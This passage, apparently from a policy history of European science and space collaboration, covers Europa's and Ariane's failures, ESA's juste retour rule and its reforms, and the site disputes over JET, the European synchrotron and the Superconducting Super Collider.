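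Both firms were German, so the worst fault the commission described lay within one country's share of the rocket. Giving the whole third stage to one country had not ensured that anyone checked its wiring. The case is therefore stronger evidence for putting someone in charge of interfaces than for keeping work within national borders, though borders probably made it harder to put anyone in charge.

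The commission considered the guidance computer defective because the standards of manufacture and inspection had been too low. The computer was a prototype from the British Jaguar fighter programme, which had since replaced it, and no one else was using it operationally. Later summaries tend to simplify the commission's findings. Inventing Europe's *Europe goes up with a bang*, for example, attributes the disaster to how the parts were joined and not to the parts themselves.

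The commission did not recommend giving up on Europa, which is some reason to doubt that Aubinière's position at CNES biased its findings, even though CNES put forward its own launcher a few months later. The commission judged the rocket unfit to fly in its existing state and proposed turning the Secretariat into a real technical authority with power over the contractors. It thought Europa II could fly again in the summer of 1973 with a further 21 to 27 million units. ELDO's members hesitated and then cancelled the programme in April 1973, when the next rocket was already on its way to Guiana.

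### Ariane and the lead agency

In September 1972 CNES published a plan for a French launcher, which later became Ariane. It reused the first stage designed for Europa III, a more powerful successor that ELDO had been studying. The second stage would use the same materials and type of engine as the first, and the engine for the third was already well advanced. CNES estimated the cost at 1,700 million francs plus a 10% contingency, compared with more than 3,000 million for Europa III.

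France offered the project to its partners that December. France would pay about 60% of the cost and bear the development risks, and CNES would be in charge. A French prime contractor would choose foreign firms on cost, timing and quality. CNES had technical authority and answered to the government that would lose most if the project failed, so it had a strong reason to reject bad work. ELDO's Secretariat, by contrast, had answered to governments that each wanted to protect their own firms.

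The other governments still wanted something in return. Germany preferred to work with the United States on Spacelab, a laboratory that would fly inside the Space Shuttle. Britain wanted support for Marots, a satellite for communication with ships. Under the package agreed in July 1973, France contributed to Spacelab, Germany offered about 18.5% of the cost of the launcher, and Britain offered about 1.8% on condition that France helped to pay for Marots. British firms would also supply Ariane's guidance system. Governments still shared out the work, but each of the three largest now led a project it wanted, so they no longer had to divide one rocket in a way that satisfied everyone. This is probably the most useful part of the bargain for other shared facilities, although it requires several projects that interest different members.

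The draft agreement set Ariane's development budget at 445 million units in 1973 prices, including a contingency. The rocket first flew on 24 December 1979, a little over six years after the deal, and reached orbit. Nine of the first version's 11 launches succeeded. Ariane 4, which flew from 1988 to 2003, succeeded in 113 of 116 launches.

### Two losses with Ariane 5

A strong lead agency did not prevent every serious mistake. Ariane 5, a largely new rocket, lasted only about 40 seconds on its first flight on 4 June 1996. According to ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996), the two inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's position and motion, failed at the same time. The engine nozzles then swung to their extreme positions, making the rocket veer sharply. The links between the boosters and the main body broke, which triggered the self-destruct system.

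The reference systems and their software came from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, and a number related to that speed became too large for the space the software reserved for it. The unit shut down, and its backup, running the same software, had already failed in the same way. The calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. As Furniss reported in Flight International, engineers had not tested the system for the new rocket's flight conditions. The failure destroyed four scientific satellites worth more than $500 million, and the corrective measures could cost up to $320 million more.

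This problem was closer to the magnet failure at CERN than to Europa's problem. With both Ariane 5 and the CERN magnets, a central authority had the power to find the error but did not use it well enough. The Ariane 5 equipment had worked well on Ariane 4, and nobody needed a foreign government's permission to test it under Ariane 5 conditions.

The inquiry board did, however, think the partners could work together better. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes a call for close engineering cooperation, with "clear-cut authority and responsibility" and simple interfaces between partners. Roger Bonnet, a senior ESA official, told Furniss more bluntly that the inquiry had shown the programme's management to be faulty. But the call for cooperation was only one of 14 recommendations, and many of the others concerned software and testing, so it would be an overstatement to call the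 accident mainly a failure of international cooperation.

The second loss came in December 2002, on the first flight of a more powerful version, Ariane 5 ECA. The rocket veered off course about 456 seconds into the flight and was destroyed, along with two satellites worth €600 million. The inquiry board reported in January 2003 that the apparent cause was a leak in the cooling system, according to Universe Today's *Ariane Inquiry Board Submits its Findings* (2003). The leak was in the nozzle of the new main engine, where coolant flows through the walls to stop them overheating. Several layers of contractors could make such a weakness harder to spot, but a single company could also build a nozzle that leaks, so the finding does not show that the contracting arrangements caused the accident.

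In May 2003 European ministers nevertheless made one company, EADS, prime contractor for the whole rocket. Until then CNES had managed development, while Arianespace, the company that sold the launches, bought the main parts from several manufacturers. EADS now had to deliver a complete rocket and take responsibility for how its parts fitted together. The accident probably contributed to the decision, but ministers also had a commercial reason to simplify production, because Ariane was struggling in a weak launch market. The new version flew successfully in February 2005.

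### What else could explain Europa's failure

The terms of funding mattered more than the size of the budgets, because France's promise to carry the development risks spared Ariane the yearly arguments over who would pay for overruns. A shortage of money does not convincingly explain Europa's failure. In 1968 ELDO's members expected Europa to cost at least 710 million units before cuts, well above the 445 million later budgeted for Ariane, even though Ariane's figure was in 1973 prices, which inflation had raised. Part of Europa's spending also helped Ariane, which inherited design work and a launch base from it.

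Experience is a better explanation. When Germany began work on the third stage in 1961, it had no space agency and started almost from nothing. By the time of the Ariane agreement, French engineers had launched satellites with Diamant, a smaller national rocket, and firms across Europe had learned from a decade of failures. Some of the trouble with Coralie and the German stage might well have happened under any form of management.

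Political support differed too. In the mid-1960s France refused to fund Europa beyond the existing plan unless ELDO changed course, and some British officials hoped the organisation would "die a natural death", according to *A Vertical Empire*. Britain's hostility badly damaged ELDO's budgets and planning, but it does not seem to have harmed the engineering of the British stage, which was the most reliable part of the rocket.

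The European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), Bondi's organisation for scientific satellites, is a fairer comparison for Europa than Ariane is. It operated in the same years as ELDO, and its main funders were the same governments, with the same quarrels and much the same industries. But ESRO could sign its own contracts, and its director general had real executive power. In 1968 it put three satellites into orbit in a little over six months, while ELDO was still trying to get its upper stages to work. ESRO had the easier job, because it built fairly small satellites and launched them on American rockets, but its record suggests that disunited governments could build complicated machines together if they let a central body manage the contractors. Such a body might still have lost several early Europa flights, but it would have had a much better chance of finding the bad wiring in F11 before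 launch.

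## Juste retour at the European Space Agency, 1975 to 2026

When ESA replaced ELDO and ESRO in 1975, it inherited ESRO's power to sign and manage its own contracts. It also inherited ESRO's juste retour rule, which covered the technically interesting contracts. Early returns under ESRO had been very uneven. *Reflections on Europe in Space* (Krige and Russo, 1994) gives return coefficients for the mid-1960s of about 2 for France, 0.75 for Italy, and between 0.3 and 0.4 for Spain and Denmark. Spain threatened to leave ESRO in 1968, and Denmark did the same in 1970.

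Italy went further in 1968 and refused to pay for two satellites that had gone far over budget and gave Italian industry very little work. Its refusal set a precedent, and governments later became free to choose which programmes they paid for. The main exception was science, which they made compulsory because they feared that too few countries would fund it otherwise. ESA still works this way. According to ESA, mandatory activities, mostly science, make up about 20% of what members pay, and each state's share depends on its national income. The other 80% goes to optional programmes such as rockets, telecommunications and Earth observation, where each government decides how much to contribute.

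An ESA member that dislikes its share of the work can therefore contribute less money next time. The case for juste retour at ESA depends mostly on members being able to do this.

### The formula and a worked example

Article VII of ESA's Convention, reprinted in ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution*, requires the agency to use free competitive bidding unless this conflicts with the other aims of its industrial policy. One of those aims is for all member states to participate equitably, taking into account their financial contributions. ESA may therefore put a fair distribution of work ahead of the cheapest bid.

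Annex V of the Convention defines a state's return coefficient as its share of contracts divided by its share of contributions. Ideally every state has a coefficient of 1. JAXA, Japan's space agency, has published the Convention online.

Suppose a state pays 10% of the cost of a programme that awards €1 billion in contracts, and its firms win €80 million. Its share of the contracts is 8%, so its coefficient is 0.8. To raise the coefficient to 1, ESA has to steer another €20 million of the work to the state's firms, and firms in other countries lose the same amount. If ESA has already awarded the whole €1 billion and corrects the balance with additional contracts, the state's firms need about €22.2 million more, because the new contracts also increase the total.

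ESA's Council weights contracts by technological interest, which makes it harder to satisfy a country with routine work. If €20 million of the €80 million were for work with a weight of one half, and everything else counted in full, the state would have €70 million of the €990 million in weighted contracts. Its coefficient would fall to about 0.71.

A state with a coefficient of 1 still gets back less than it pays in. About 85% of contributions return to members as contracts, according to *Relaunching Europe's Space Economy* (Veugelers, Sekut and Nicoli, 2025), a study for the Brussels think tank Bruegel. The rest presumably pays for ESA's own staff and facilities. European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* gives a return of between 0.9 and 0.95 for all member states over five years. This can't be every member's coefficient under the Convention,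 because the coefficients, weighted by what each state pays, have to average exactly 1. It may be a guaranteed minimum, or the ratio of contracts received to money paid in.

### When a country falls behind

ESA calculates the coefficients every quarter and reviews them formally every three years. The Convention set the lowest acceptable coefficient at 0.8 for the first three years, the same fraction that ELDO's ministers had promised in 1966. The Council can change this limit but cannot set it below 0.8. The state in the example would have been exactly at the original limit, so it would have had no right to redress.

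If a state is below the limit at a review, ESA's director general must propose a way to correct the imbalance within a year under the agency's normal contracting rules. If that fails, the director general must propose measures that put correcting the imbalance ahead of those rules.

By the end of 1996 the limit had risen to 0.96, and Finland, Sweden and Switzerland were below it. Sweden and Switzerland were together short of 33 million ECU of work (the ECU was the forerunner of the euro), according to ESA's *Resolution on the European Space Agency's industrial policy* (1997). Ministers decided that every member with a surplus above 10 million ECU would help to cover special measures for the two countries, in proportion to its surplus. They also decided to close the accounts, which ESA had kept cumulatively since 1972, and start new ones in January 2000. Under the old accounts, an imbalance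 from the 1970s could have kept affecting who won contracts decades later.

ESA also sets minimum returns for each category of programme, and a surplus in one programme cannot make up for a shortfall in another. If the state in the example had a coefficient of 1.2 in a second programme of the same size, its overall return would be balanced, but ESA would still owe it work in the first. Each additional minimum leaves ESA fewer acceptable ways to divide the work.

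### How the rule shapes a bid

A prime contractor is the company that signs the main contract and hires the other firms. ESA tells companies preparing a bid to divide their team's work among countries in proportion to each state's contribution to the project. Some invitations to tender are open only to firms from named countries. ESA decides a company's nationality partly by where it does the work, so it audits companies to check this, paying particular attention to subsidiaries.

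Suppose a German company bids €300 million to build a satellite that Germany, Italy and Norway are funding in the proportions 50, 30 and 20. It needs to place about €90 million of work in Italy and €60 million in Norway. If only one Norwegian firm can make anything suitable, every bidder needs that firm, so it has little reason to offer a low price. Veugelers and colleagues call this "geofencing" and think it is common in the space industry, because high fixed costs often leave a country with only one or a few capable firms. They also argue that the rule pushes companies that might otherwise have bid against each other into large international consortia.

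*The future of European competitiveness* (2024), a report for the European Commission by former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi, makes similar criticisms. It objects to artificially complicated supply chains, contracts that bypass the most competitive firms, and duplicated capacity in small markets. Duplication can arise when several countries want the same kind of work, and ESA then supports two makers of a part although Europe buys barely enough for one. But a reply from the European Space Policy Institute (ESPI) in Vienna, *The Draghi Report* (2024), counts a diverse set of suppliers as a benefit because it makes Europe less vulnerable if one of them fails. Whether a second supplier is worth the cost depends on the part, and neither report examines a specific case.

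Draghi also argues that companies cannot replace suppliers who perform badly, which delays projects and raises their cost. Veugelers and colleagues quote Pierre Godart, the head of ArianeGroup's German business: "even if I have suppliers who are not performing, I cannot change them". Godart is not neutral, because ArianeGroup would gain from more freedom to choose its suppliers. But this is the most convincing of the complaints, because even ESPI, which defends juste retour, wants ESA to deal better with underperformance. ESA is in a much stronger position than ELDO's Secretariat was, because it signs the contracts, inspects the work and can reject faulty parts. But suppliers often improve because they could lose the work, and juste retour weakens that threat.

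The rule has probably helped smaller countries to build space industries. In the 1960s Spanish and Danish firms won less than half of their countries' fair share of contracts, but in 1996 neither country fell below the much stricter limit that then applied. Draghi's report accepts that juste retour helped members to develop space technology and bring their firms into the industry. However, guaranteed orders do not show that those firms could survive without them. Governments also work to improve their returns. The UK government's *ESA Evaluation Synthesis Report* credits the UK Space Agency with a "concerted and successful effort" to raise Britain's.

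### What the rule costs

There seems to be no published estimate of how much juste retour adds to the price of a European rocket or satellite. A 2011 audit of Ariane 5 probably came closest. Member governments had demanded it because Arianespace still needed about €120 million a year in aid after eight years of successful flights. Officials told SpaceNews that the auditors had found that only marginal savings were possible unless governments gave up juste retour, which spread Ariane's contracts across a dozen countries.

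Alain Charmeau, who ran the prime contractor, put the possible savings at perhaps 5%. This seems to be what Ariane's makers could save with the existing national shares in place, rather than the cost of juste retour. Charmeau also warned that qualification tests for a new supplier's components would offset some of the savings. ESA's director general at the time, Jean-Jacques Dordain, had said repeatedly that dropping the rule might save a substantial amount. Dordain knew the programme well, but "substantial" is too vague to use as an estimate.

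ESA was also asking firms outside the Ariane programme for binding quotes on some of the rocket's components. Comparing those quotes with what Arianespace was paying would have given at least a rough measure of the cost, but ESA said it would not publish the results of its review.

ESA takes about 33 weeks on average to process a procurement contract, while NASA takes 18, according to *Building a European Competitive Edge in Space* (Des Dorides, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Brussels think tank CEPS. Some of the gap may come from checking national shares, but ESA differs from NASA in many other ways, including having 23 member governments. Eurospace, the space industry's trade association, argues in *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return* that the problem is the fragmentation and the large control system that come with the juste retour rule, not the rule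 itself. This is a weak defence of the rule, because Eurospace also calls the fragmentation inevitable.

Econometric work has not produced a figure either. The statistical study of firms that supplied CERN's Large Hadron Collider did not estimate how much more CERN paid because of its distribution rule.

Programmes that ESA manages for the European Union, such as the satellite navigation system Galileo, follow EU procurement rules and are exempt from juste retour, so they offer a possible comparison. One example is the EU's planned communications network, IRIS², which will have 290 satellites and a budget of €10.6 billion over 12 years. According to ESPI, the procurement ended up with a single consortium, and pressure from governments led to delays and higher prices. A single case proves little, but this one suggests that abolishing juste retour would not create much competition where Europe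 has only a few firms of the right size.

Europe's share of the world market for building and launching spacecraft fell from 21% in 2008 to 10% in 2023, according to Des Dorides and colleagues. This fall is weak evidence against the rule, because the rule also applied when Ariane led the market for commercial launches. Over the same period, SpaceX developed rockets with reusable first stages, and by 2023 public spending on space in the United States was more than five times that of the EU and its members. Draghi's report acknowledges that juste retour worked in the past but argues that faster competition has made it outdated. This is plausible, particularly for rockets. A reusable rocket leaves less manufacturing to share out, so governments that pay for factory work at home may have had less reason to want one.

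### Whether members would still pay

Draghi recommended abolishing juste retour. Veugelers and colleagues agree and want ESA to choose the best bidder wherever it is located. They point to NASA's programme for buying cargo flights to the International Space Station, for which companies competed. Des Dorides and colleagues instead want ESA to move gradually to a system based on merit. Besides reforming how states contribute, they suggest measuring returns across a whole field of activity, or letting states move contributions between programmes in the same field.

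ESA replies that governments contribute because of juste retour. After a Council meeting in December 2024, its director general, Josef Aschbacher, called it "a very fundamental rule" and said that member states had strongly supported it. ESPI makes the same argument and adds that Draghi's proposal does not adequately address the risk of losing governments' contributions.

The main question is how far subscriptions would fall if ESA abolished juste retour. If the rule adds 10% to the cost of everything ESA buys, a budget of €22.3 billion buys only what €20.3 billion would buy under open competition. Abolishing it would then let ESA buy more as long as subscriptions fell by less than €2 billion, or about 9%. If the rule adds 30%, ESA could afford to lose about €5.1 billion. Without a good estimate of either the extra cost or the likely loss of subscriptions, both sides are largely guessing.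 The calculation also leaves out any value governments place on having their own space industries.

ESA's members committed €22.3 billion at a ministerial meeting in Bremen in November 2025. This was the largest amount in the agency's history and 31% more than in 2022, or 17% more after inflation (ESA, 2025). ESA also announced letters of intent to study new centres in Poland and Norway, so it has sites to offer as well as contracts.

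Governments have been willing to pay a lot of money under juste retour, but there is no clear evidence here that they paid more because of it, since the rule also applied in 2022, when they committed much less. Europe's worsening security is a more likely reason for the increase, and some of the new money was for a programme with military uses. Spain's and Denmark's threats to leave ESRO, and Italy's refusal to pay for the two satellites, are better evidence for ESA's argument, although they are more than 50 years old and came from countries that were getting well below their share.

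### Holding the competition first

Under ESA's main reform, "fair contribution", companies form whatever teams they like and compete for the work, and governments then adjust their payments to match what their firms have won. In the earlier example, the state had promised €100 million and its firms won €80 million. Under juste retour, ESA would move €20 million of work to that state. Under fair contribution, the work would stay with the winning team, the state would pay €80 million, and the countries whose firms had won the other €20 million would pay for it.

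Both methods bring the coefficient to 1, but they put the risk on different parties. Juste retour requires the prime contractor to find suitable partners in every paying country, while fair contribution requires governments to accept a bill they cannot know in advance. If the countries that won extra work refuse to pay for it, the programme is €20 million short. A small country without competitive firms would win no work and pay nothing, so ESA could lose some of the contributors that juste retour was meant to attract.

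ESA's ministers had already agreed to a limited version of this idea in 1997, for new optional development programmes. A winning team had to give each country at least 80% of the work its promised contribution would have earned, and a country's payment could rise to at most 120% of what it had promised. For a country that had promised 100 million ECU, the scheme would have worked roughly as follows.

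| Work for its firms in the bid, million ECU | What the country pays, million ECU |
|---|---|
| 70 | Bid not acceptable |
| 85 | 85 |
| 110 | 110 |
| 130 | 120 |

These limits would have made the bills more predictable but kept part of the old constraint, because a team would still have had to find work for every country. ESPI noted in 2024 that ESA was already adjusting contributions in this way, particularly in telecommunications, and planned to do it more widely. In December 2024, a group of officials and industry representatives advised ESA to keep juste retour but apply it more simply, with fewer separate returns to balance and more flexible programmes.

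### The European Launcher Challenge

ESA chose to try out fair contribution in the European Launcher Challenge, which supports companies developing new rockets. The companies had to build their rockets in ESA or EU member states and launch them from European territory, according to ESA, but they did not have to choose suppliers to match national contributions. Some industry officials doubted that governments would accept the new policy, as de Selding reported in *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules*.

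ESA called for proposals for the European Launcher Challenge in March 2025 and preselected five companies in July. At the Bremen meeting in November, governments decided how much to give each company. They committed €902 million in all, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Awards €544 Million in European Launcher Challenge Contracts*. The companies submitted their final proposals by April 2026. On 27 August, ESA announced contracts worth €544 million with the German companies Isar Aerospace and Rocket Factory Augsburg and the Spanish company PLD Space. ESA was still negotiating a contract with the French company MaiaSpace, according to Großwald's *ESA Signs Launcher Challenge Contracts With Isar, RFA and PLD Space*.

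The competition only partly preceded the funding, because governments allocated their money to particular companies before the final proposals came in. A shortlisted company probably had little chance without its own government's support, however good its rocket. The trial freed companies to choose their suppliers, but it may have strengthened the link between governments and their national champions.

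The British contribution shows one drawback. Orbex, the British company on the shortlist, announced in February 2026 that it was going into administration, a form of insolvency. In August a significant part of Britain's money still had no recipient. If ESA had controlled a common fund, it could have given the money to the next best company.

Governments liked the arrangement, though. They offered so much money that the programme was heavily oversubscribed, according to SpaceQ's *European Space Agency DG Aschbacher highlights 2026 milestones in annual address*. This supports ESA's view that governments pay more readily when they know who will receive the money. It is weaker evidence about whether they would pay for a competition that their own firms might lose.

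Isar's rocket reached orbit for the first time on 5 September 2026, on its second flight, and released five satellites. SpaceQ describes this as the first orbital launch by a commercial company from western Europe. The launch came nine days after ESA announced the contracts, so the new funding can hardly have produced the success, but ESA does seem to have picked a capable company. The contracts require each of the three companies to reach orbit before 2028. All three had originally promised to do so in 2026, as de Selding noted in *ESA Awards $634 Million in European Launcher Challenge Contracts*.

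The Challenge is also a relatively easy test of fair contribution because new companies, unlike Ariane's makers, do not have long-standing suppliers in a dozen countries whose governments expect the work to continue. The contracts include launches for ESA up to 2030, and their prices should make it clearer whether a free choice of suppliers makes European rockets cheaper.

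## Rival hosts, 1973 to 1993: JET, the European synchrotron and the Superconducting Super Collider

ESA can spread its contracts over many programmes, but a single large machine needs a single site. In the 1970s European ministers spent nearly two years deciding where to put a fusion experiment, and in the 1980s European governments took about five years to place an X-ray source. The United States chose a site for a particle accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider, in 19 months, but abandoned the machine about five years later, after its estimated cost had more than doubled. The Super Collider was controlled by one national government and had no juste retour, so comparing it with the European projects helps show how much of the trouble at shared facilities comes from sharing.

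### JET: Culham or Garching

The Joint European Torus (JET) was a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. A design team led by the French engineer Paul-Henri Rebut began work in September 1973 at Culham, the British fusion laboratory near Oxford, and finished the conceptual design in 1975. Meanwhile, a committee rated the candidate sites. *The Joint European Torus* (Sheffield, 1983), a presentation to American fusion researchers, gives the committee's ratings.

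| Site | Electrical power | Safe handling of radioactive material | Supporting facilities | Social aspects | Major fusion laboratory already there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ispra, Italy | Excellent | Very good | Good | Excellent | No |
| Cadarache, France | Good | Excellent | Good | Very good | No |
| Jülich, Germany | Very good | Very good | Very good | Fair | Yes |
| Garching, Germany | Good | Fair | Good | Very good | Yes |
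| Culham, Britain | Very good | Fair | Good | Fair | Yes |
| Mol, Belgium | Fair | Very good | Fair | Good | No |

Ispra, which already had a European Community research centre, did best on the committee's four criteria, and the European Commission proposed it. Britain, France and Germany were hostile. The member states' ambassadors in Brussels then backed a fifth criterion, existing expertise in fusion, which counted against Ispra, Cadarache and Mol. The criterion was reasonable, but JET's own staff would have made a strong team anywhere, and other fusion work could have moved there too. As in CERN's dispute of the 1960s, the argument over which criteria to use mattered more than the ratings. The two remaining sites, Culham and Garching, had some of the weakest ratings.

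Research ministers failed to agree on a site in February 1976 (Hansard (1976), the record of British parliamentary debates). In March 1977 they narrowed the choice to Culham and Garching, but some governments would not choose a site until they knew how JET would be run, and others rejected the proposed management plan (Hansard (1977)). Heads of government failed to settle the matter in June, as did foreign ministers in July and September. British lobbying may have made things worse. A member of the House of Lords reported complaints in Brussels that Britain's "rather crude tactics" had irritated Belgium and the Netherlands (Hansard (1977)). Ministers had by then agreed to start winding down the design team, and Sheffield thinks the deadlock nearly ended the project.

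The deadlock over JET's site ended within nine days. On 17 October 1977 foreign ministers accepted a compromise on management and staff. The next day German commandos, with British help, freed the passengers of a hijacked Lufthansa aircraft in Mogadishu, Somalia. On 25 October research ministers chose Culham. Sheffield includes the rescue in his chronology of the decision, and German gratitude may well have made it easier to give up Garching. But the foreign ministers had removed the other obstacle, the dispute over management, the day before the rescue.

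The Community's budget covered 80% of JET's costs, Britain as host paid 10%, and the participating organisations together paid the other 10%. Britain also had to prepare the site at its own expense and take responsibility for dismantling the machine.

Ministers approved construction in May 1978, and JET started operating on schedule in June 1983. The cost estimate rose from 184.6 million European units of account in 1977 prices to 201.5 million in 1979 prices, a 9% increase, which was less than inflation. Sheffield gives the governments much of the credit for leaving technical decisions to the project. The team had also placed contracts in phases, so firms could begin work before ministers approved construction. He thinks the project's main technical weakness was that it did not control the development of the heating systems and measuring instruments.

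Choosing a site therefore delayed JET far more than construction did. Sheffield argued that "the best site is the site chosen", and so advised the Americans to check that a site meets the minimum requirements and then stop comparing.

### Two employers at one laboratory

The compromise of October 1977 had a flaw that took much longer to fix. Everyone at JET worked under the same director, but in practice the host organisation, the UK Atomic Energy Authority, employed the British staff, while the Commission employed people from other countries and paid them considerably more for similar work. There was some reason for this arrangement, because a single pay scale at the Commission's rates would have caused resentment among the Authority's other staff at Culham.

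British staff challenged the staffing rule in court. The European Court of Justice ruled against them in 1987, accepting that the host organisation's special position justified the difference in treatment. In 1996 a lower European court decided that it no longer did, and in 2004, more than four years after the joint undertaking that ran JET had closed, that court ordered the Commission to compensate former staff. The rule had helped to settle the argument over the site but led to more than 20 years of grievances, although the dispute did not stop the machine from working.

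### The European synchrotron: from Strasbourg to Grenoble

A synchrotron light source is a ring in which fast electrons give off intense X-rays as magnets bend their path. Scientists use the X-rays to study materials and biological molecules. In the mid-1970s, European researchers began planning a shared light source, the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF), through the European Science Foundation. The foundation could commission studies but had no money to build anything.

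Countries had begun to offer sites for the European synchrotron by 1980. Cramer (2020), in *The Other Europe of Big Science*, found that governments backed sites that were on their own territory or otherwise convenient for them. Italy proposed Trieste, Britain proposed Daresbury, and Denmark proposed Risø with the support of Sweden and Norway. Germany favoured the French candidate, Strasbourg, because it is next to the German border. Building at CERN would have saved money, since it had an empty accelerator tunnel. The planners rejected CERN in 1981, partly because many synchrotron scientists had disliked being secondary to particle physicists and did not want to depend on CERN's timetable.

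Most of the scientists wanted an expert panel to compare the sites, but France and Germany settled the matter between themselves. On 26 October 1984 they announced that they would build the ESRF in Grenoble and together cover between 50% and 70% of the construction cost, according to Hallonsten (2012), in *Continuity and Change in the Politics of European Scientific Collaboration*. In return, Germany reportedly received French support for building the European Transonic Windtunnel, an aircraft test facility, in Cologne. Each government got a project it wanted, as had happened with Ariane and Spacelab a decade earlier.

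The bargain does not fully explain Germany's change of mind, because the design had also improved. A German expert committee had ranked the ESRF only eighth among ten large projects in 1980, when it would have been little better than Germany's own sources. By 1984 the planners had redesigned it around special magnets, called undulators and wigglers, that make the X-rays much brighter. Physics Today's *Grenoble, It Seems, Will Get European Synchrotron Facility* (1985) describes it as the first ring designed explicitly for such magnets to produce high-energy X-rays. The long argument over the site happened to give the designers time to make these improvements.

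Grenoble replaced Strasbourg as the French candidate only in 1984. In February of that year Brian Fender, director of the Institut Laue-Langevin, a neutron research centre in Grenoble, proposed building the synchrotron next to the institute's reactor. Jacrot's *Neutrons for Science*, a history of the institute, stresses the scientific and economic case, since many researchers need both neutrons and X-rays and the two facilities could share buildings. Hallonsten stresses local politics and the support of President François Mitterrand. Both accounts are plausible. The politicians do not seem to have chosen a bad site, but they overrode the scientists' own committee, which had advised against Grenoble a few weeks before the announcement.

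Italy had offered to pay half the construction cost if the ring went to Trieste. France paid 34% and provided the land for free. Italy's better offer lost, probably because France and Germany could guarantee most of the money between them and Italy had no partner of similar size.

Italy and the Nordic countries were angry, and a committee of government delegates kept comparing sites for some months, mainly to calm them down. Most of the other countries seem to have received access to the machine rather than projects of their own. Britain's position was better because it already owned a third of the neutron institute next door. It offered only 7% of the cost, and its partners negotiated an increase to 14%, which they still considered too low. Italy joined too, and later paid 15%. It also built its own smaller synchrotron at Trieste, which opened in 1993, so there was some duplication despite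 the joint project.

Eleven countries signed the ESRF's convention in December 1988, more than four years after the Franco-German announcement. Under the convention, the members' council must find savings if the estimated construction cost exceeds its limit. The council can raise the limit only by a unanimous vote, so even the smallest member can block an increase. The ring produced its first beam in 1992, according to the ESRF, and opened to users in September 1994.

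### The Super Collider: one government, many states

The Superconducting Super Collider was to be an underground ring 53 miles (85 km) around, with about 10,000 magnets. The US Department of Energy invited site proposals in April 1987. *Federal Research* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes what followed. A committee from the national academies of sciences and engineering examined 36 proposals and found eight best qualified. New York withdrew its site because of local opposition, which left sites in Arizona, Colorado, Illinois, Michigan, North Carolina, Tennessee and Texas.

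The department listed its technical criteria in order of importance, beginning with geology and tunnelling, but told its task force not to score or rank the finalists. One reason, according to the task force's director, was to leave the energy secretary free to choose among sites with similar ratings. In the 1960s, CERN's panel had added up marks for each site, and governments whose sites lost attacked the marks. Politicians from Michigan and other losing states asked why the task force had not scored the finalists.

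Energy Secretary John Herrington announced the choice of Texas on 10 November 1988, two days after George H. W. Bush, who had represented Texas in Congress, won the presidential election. Texas had offered $1 billion towards building and running the machine. Time reported that senators from several losing states complained to President Reagan of a widespread perception that politics had influenced the decision. GAO had found the academies' part of the selection fair. Politics could still have influenced the final choice from the shortlist, but there is no clear evidence that it decided the outcome.

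The choice of site may have affected the budget less than the states' rivalry suggests. GAO (1989) noted that the academies' committee gave cost little weight because the estimates for different sites were so close. Illinois did have one clear advantage, because its site was at Fermilab, where an existing accelerator could have given the protons their first acceleration, as CERN's old synchrotron did for the machine approved in 1971. In Texas the department had to build that equipment.

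The department estimated the cost at $4.4 billion in 1988 prices. The Los Angeles Times' *Texas Site Is Official Choice for Collider* gave $5.9 billion in January 1989, which probably allowed for inflation. In 1990 the designers decided that the magnets needed a wider opening for the beam and the protons had to enter the main ring at a higher energy, which raised the estimate to more than $8 billion. By 1993 it was over $11 billion, nearly double the $5.9 billion figure.

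Support in Congress also fell. Before the site was chosen, politicians from every competing state had a local reason to vote for the machine, but afterwards only Texas was certain of a large gain. In June 1993 the House of Representatives voted 280 to 150 to end the project, one day after sparing the planned space station by a single vote. The station was also over budget, but it had contractors in many states and signed agreements with foreign partners. The contrast suggests that spreading the work may protect a project, although the two programmes differed in many other ways and some members voted mainly to cut the deficit. Congress cancelled the Super Collider that October, after the government had spent about $2 billion.

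Foreign money might have saved the Super Collider. The Congressional Budget Office's *Economic and Budgetary Aspects of the Superconducting Super Collider* (1988) discussed other sources of finance before Herrington chose the site. The government later counted on more than $1 billion from abroad, but received little beyond a small pledge from India, and Japan never agreed to contribute. The United States had settled the site and the basic design before asking others to pay, so it had little to offer them in return. European governments also had plans for their own collider at CERN, and might have refused on any terms.

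### Overruns in national and multinational projects

If multinational control were the main cause of overruns, the Super Collider should have had smaller overruns than the projects in the table below. The figures for Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, come from Muller (1987), *International Collaboration in Advanced Technology*, an Oxford doctoral thesis.

| Project | Governments | Early estimate | Later figure | Increase |
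|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde | 2 | £70 million (1962) | £1,500 million (1976) | about 21 times |
| Europa rocket | 7 | $196 million (1961) | $770 million (1968) | about 4 times |
| Super Collider | 1 | $4.4 billion (1988) | over $11 billion (1993) | 2.5 times |
| JET | 11 | 184.6 million units (1977 prices) | 201.5 million units (1979 prices) | 9% |
| CERN's 400 GeV accelerator | 10 | 1,150 million Swiss francs (1971) | Possibly lower (1976) | None reported |

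The increases include inflation. British prices roughly tripled between 1962 and 1976, so Concorde's cost rose about sevenfold in real terms. Europa's estimate also grew because its members added work. Even so, the two projects with the most governments had the smallest overruns. Both had a central team with technical authority, and long delays before approval gave their engineers time to complete the designs. The Super Collider's designers were still changing its magnets after the government had chosen the site. These five projects were not picked at random, so they cannot prove that a mature design matters more than the number of governments, but they do show that a project with a single government can still have a large overrun.

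An overrun, however, measures how wrong the first estimate was. A shared project can stay within its budget and still cost more than a national one if the budget already includes the extra cost of sharing. Measuring that extra cost requires a comparison with a similar national project, and such comparisons are rare.

Muller reviews the earlier attempts, most of which concern aircraft. One researcher, Williams, estimated that collaboration raises research and development costs by about a third and production costs by 5%. Suppose that two countries need 40 aircraft each, and that either working alone would spend 300 on development and 10 on building each aircraft. Separately, each pays 700. Together they pay 400 for development and 10.5 for each of 80 aircraft, a total of 1,240, or 620 each. Despite the higher development and production costs, each country saves 80 because they develop the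 aircraft only once. The saving could be larger for a one-off laboratory. If collaboration raised its cost by a third, two countries splitting the bill equally would each pay two-thirds of what a national laboratory costs.

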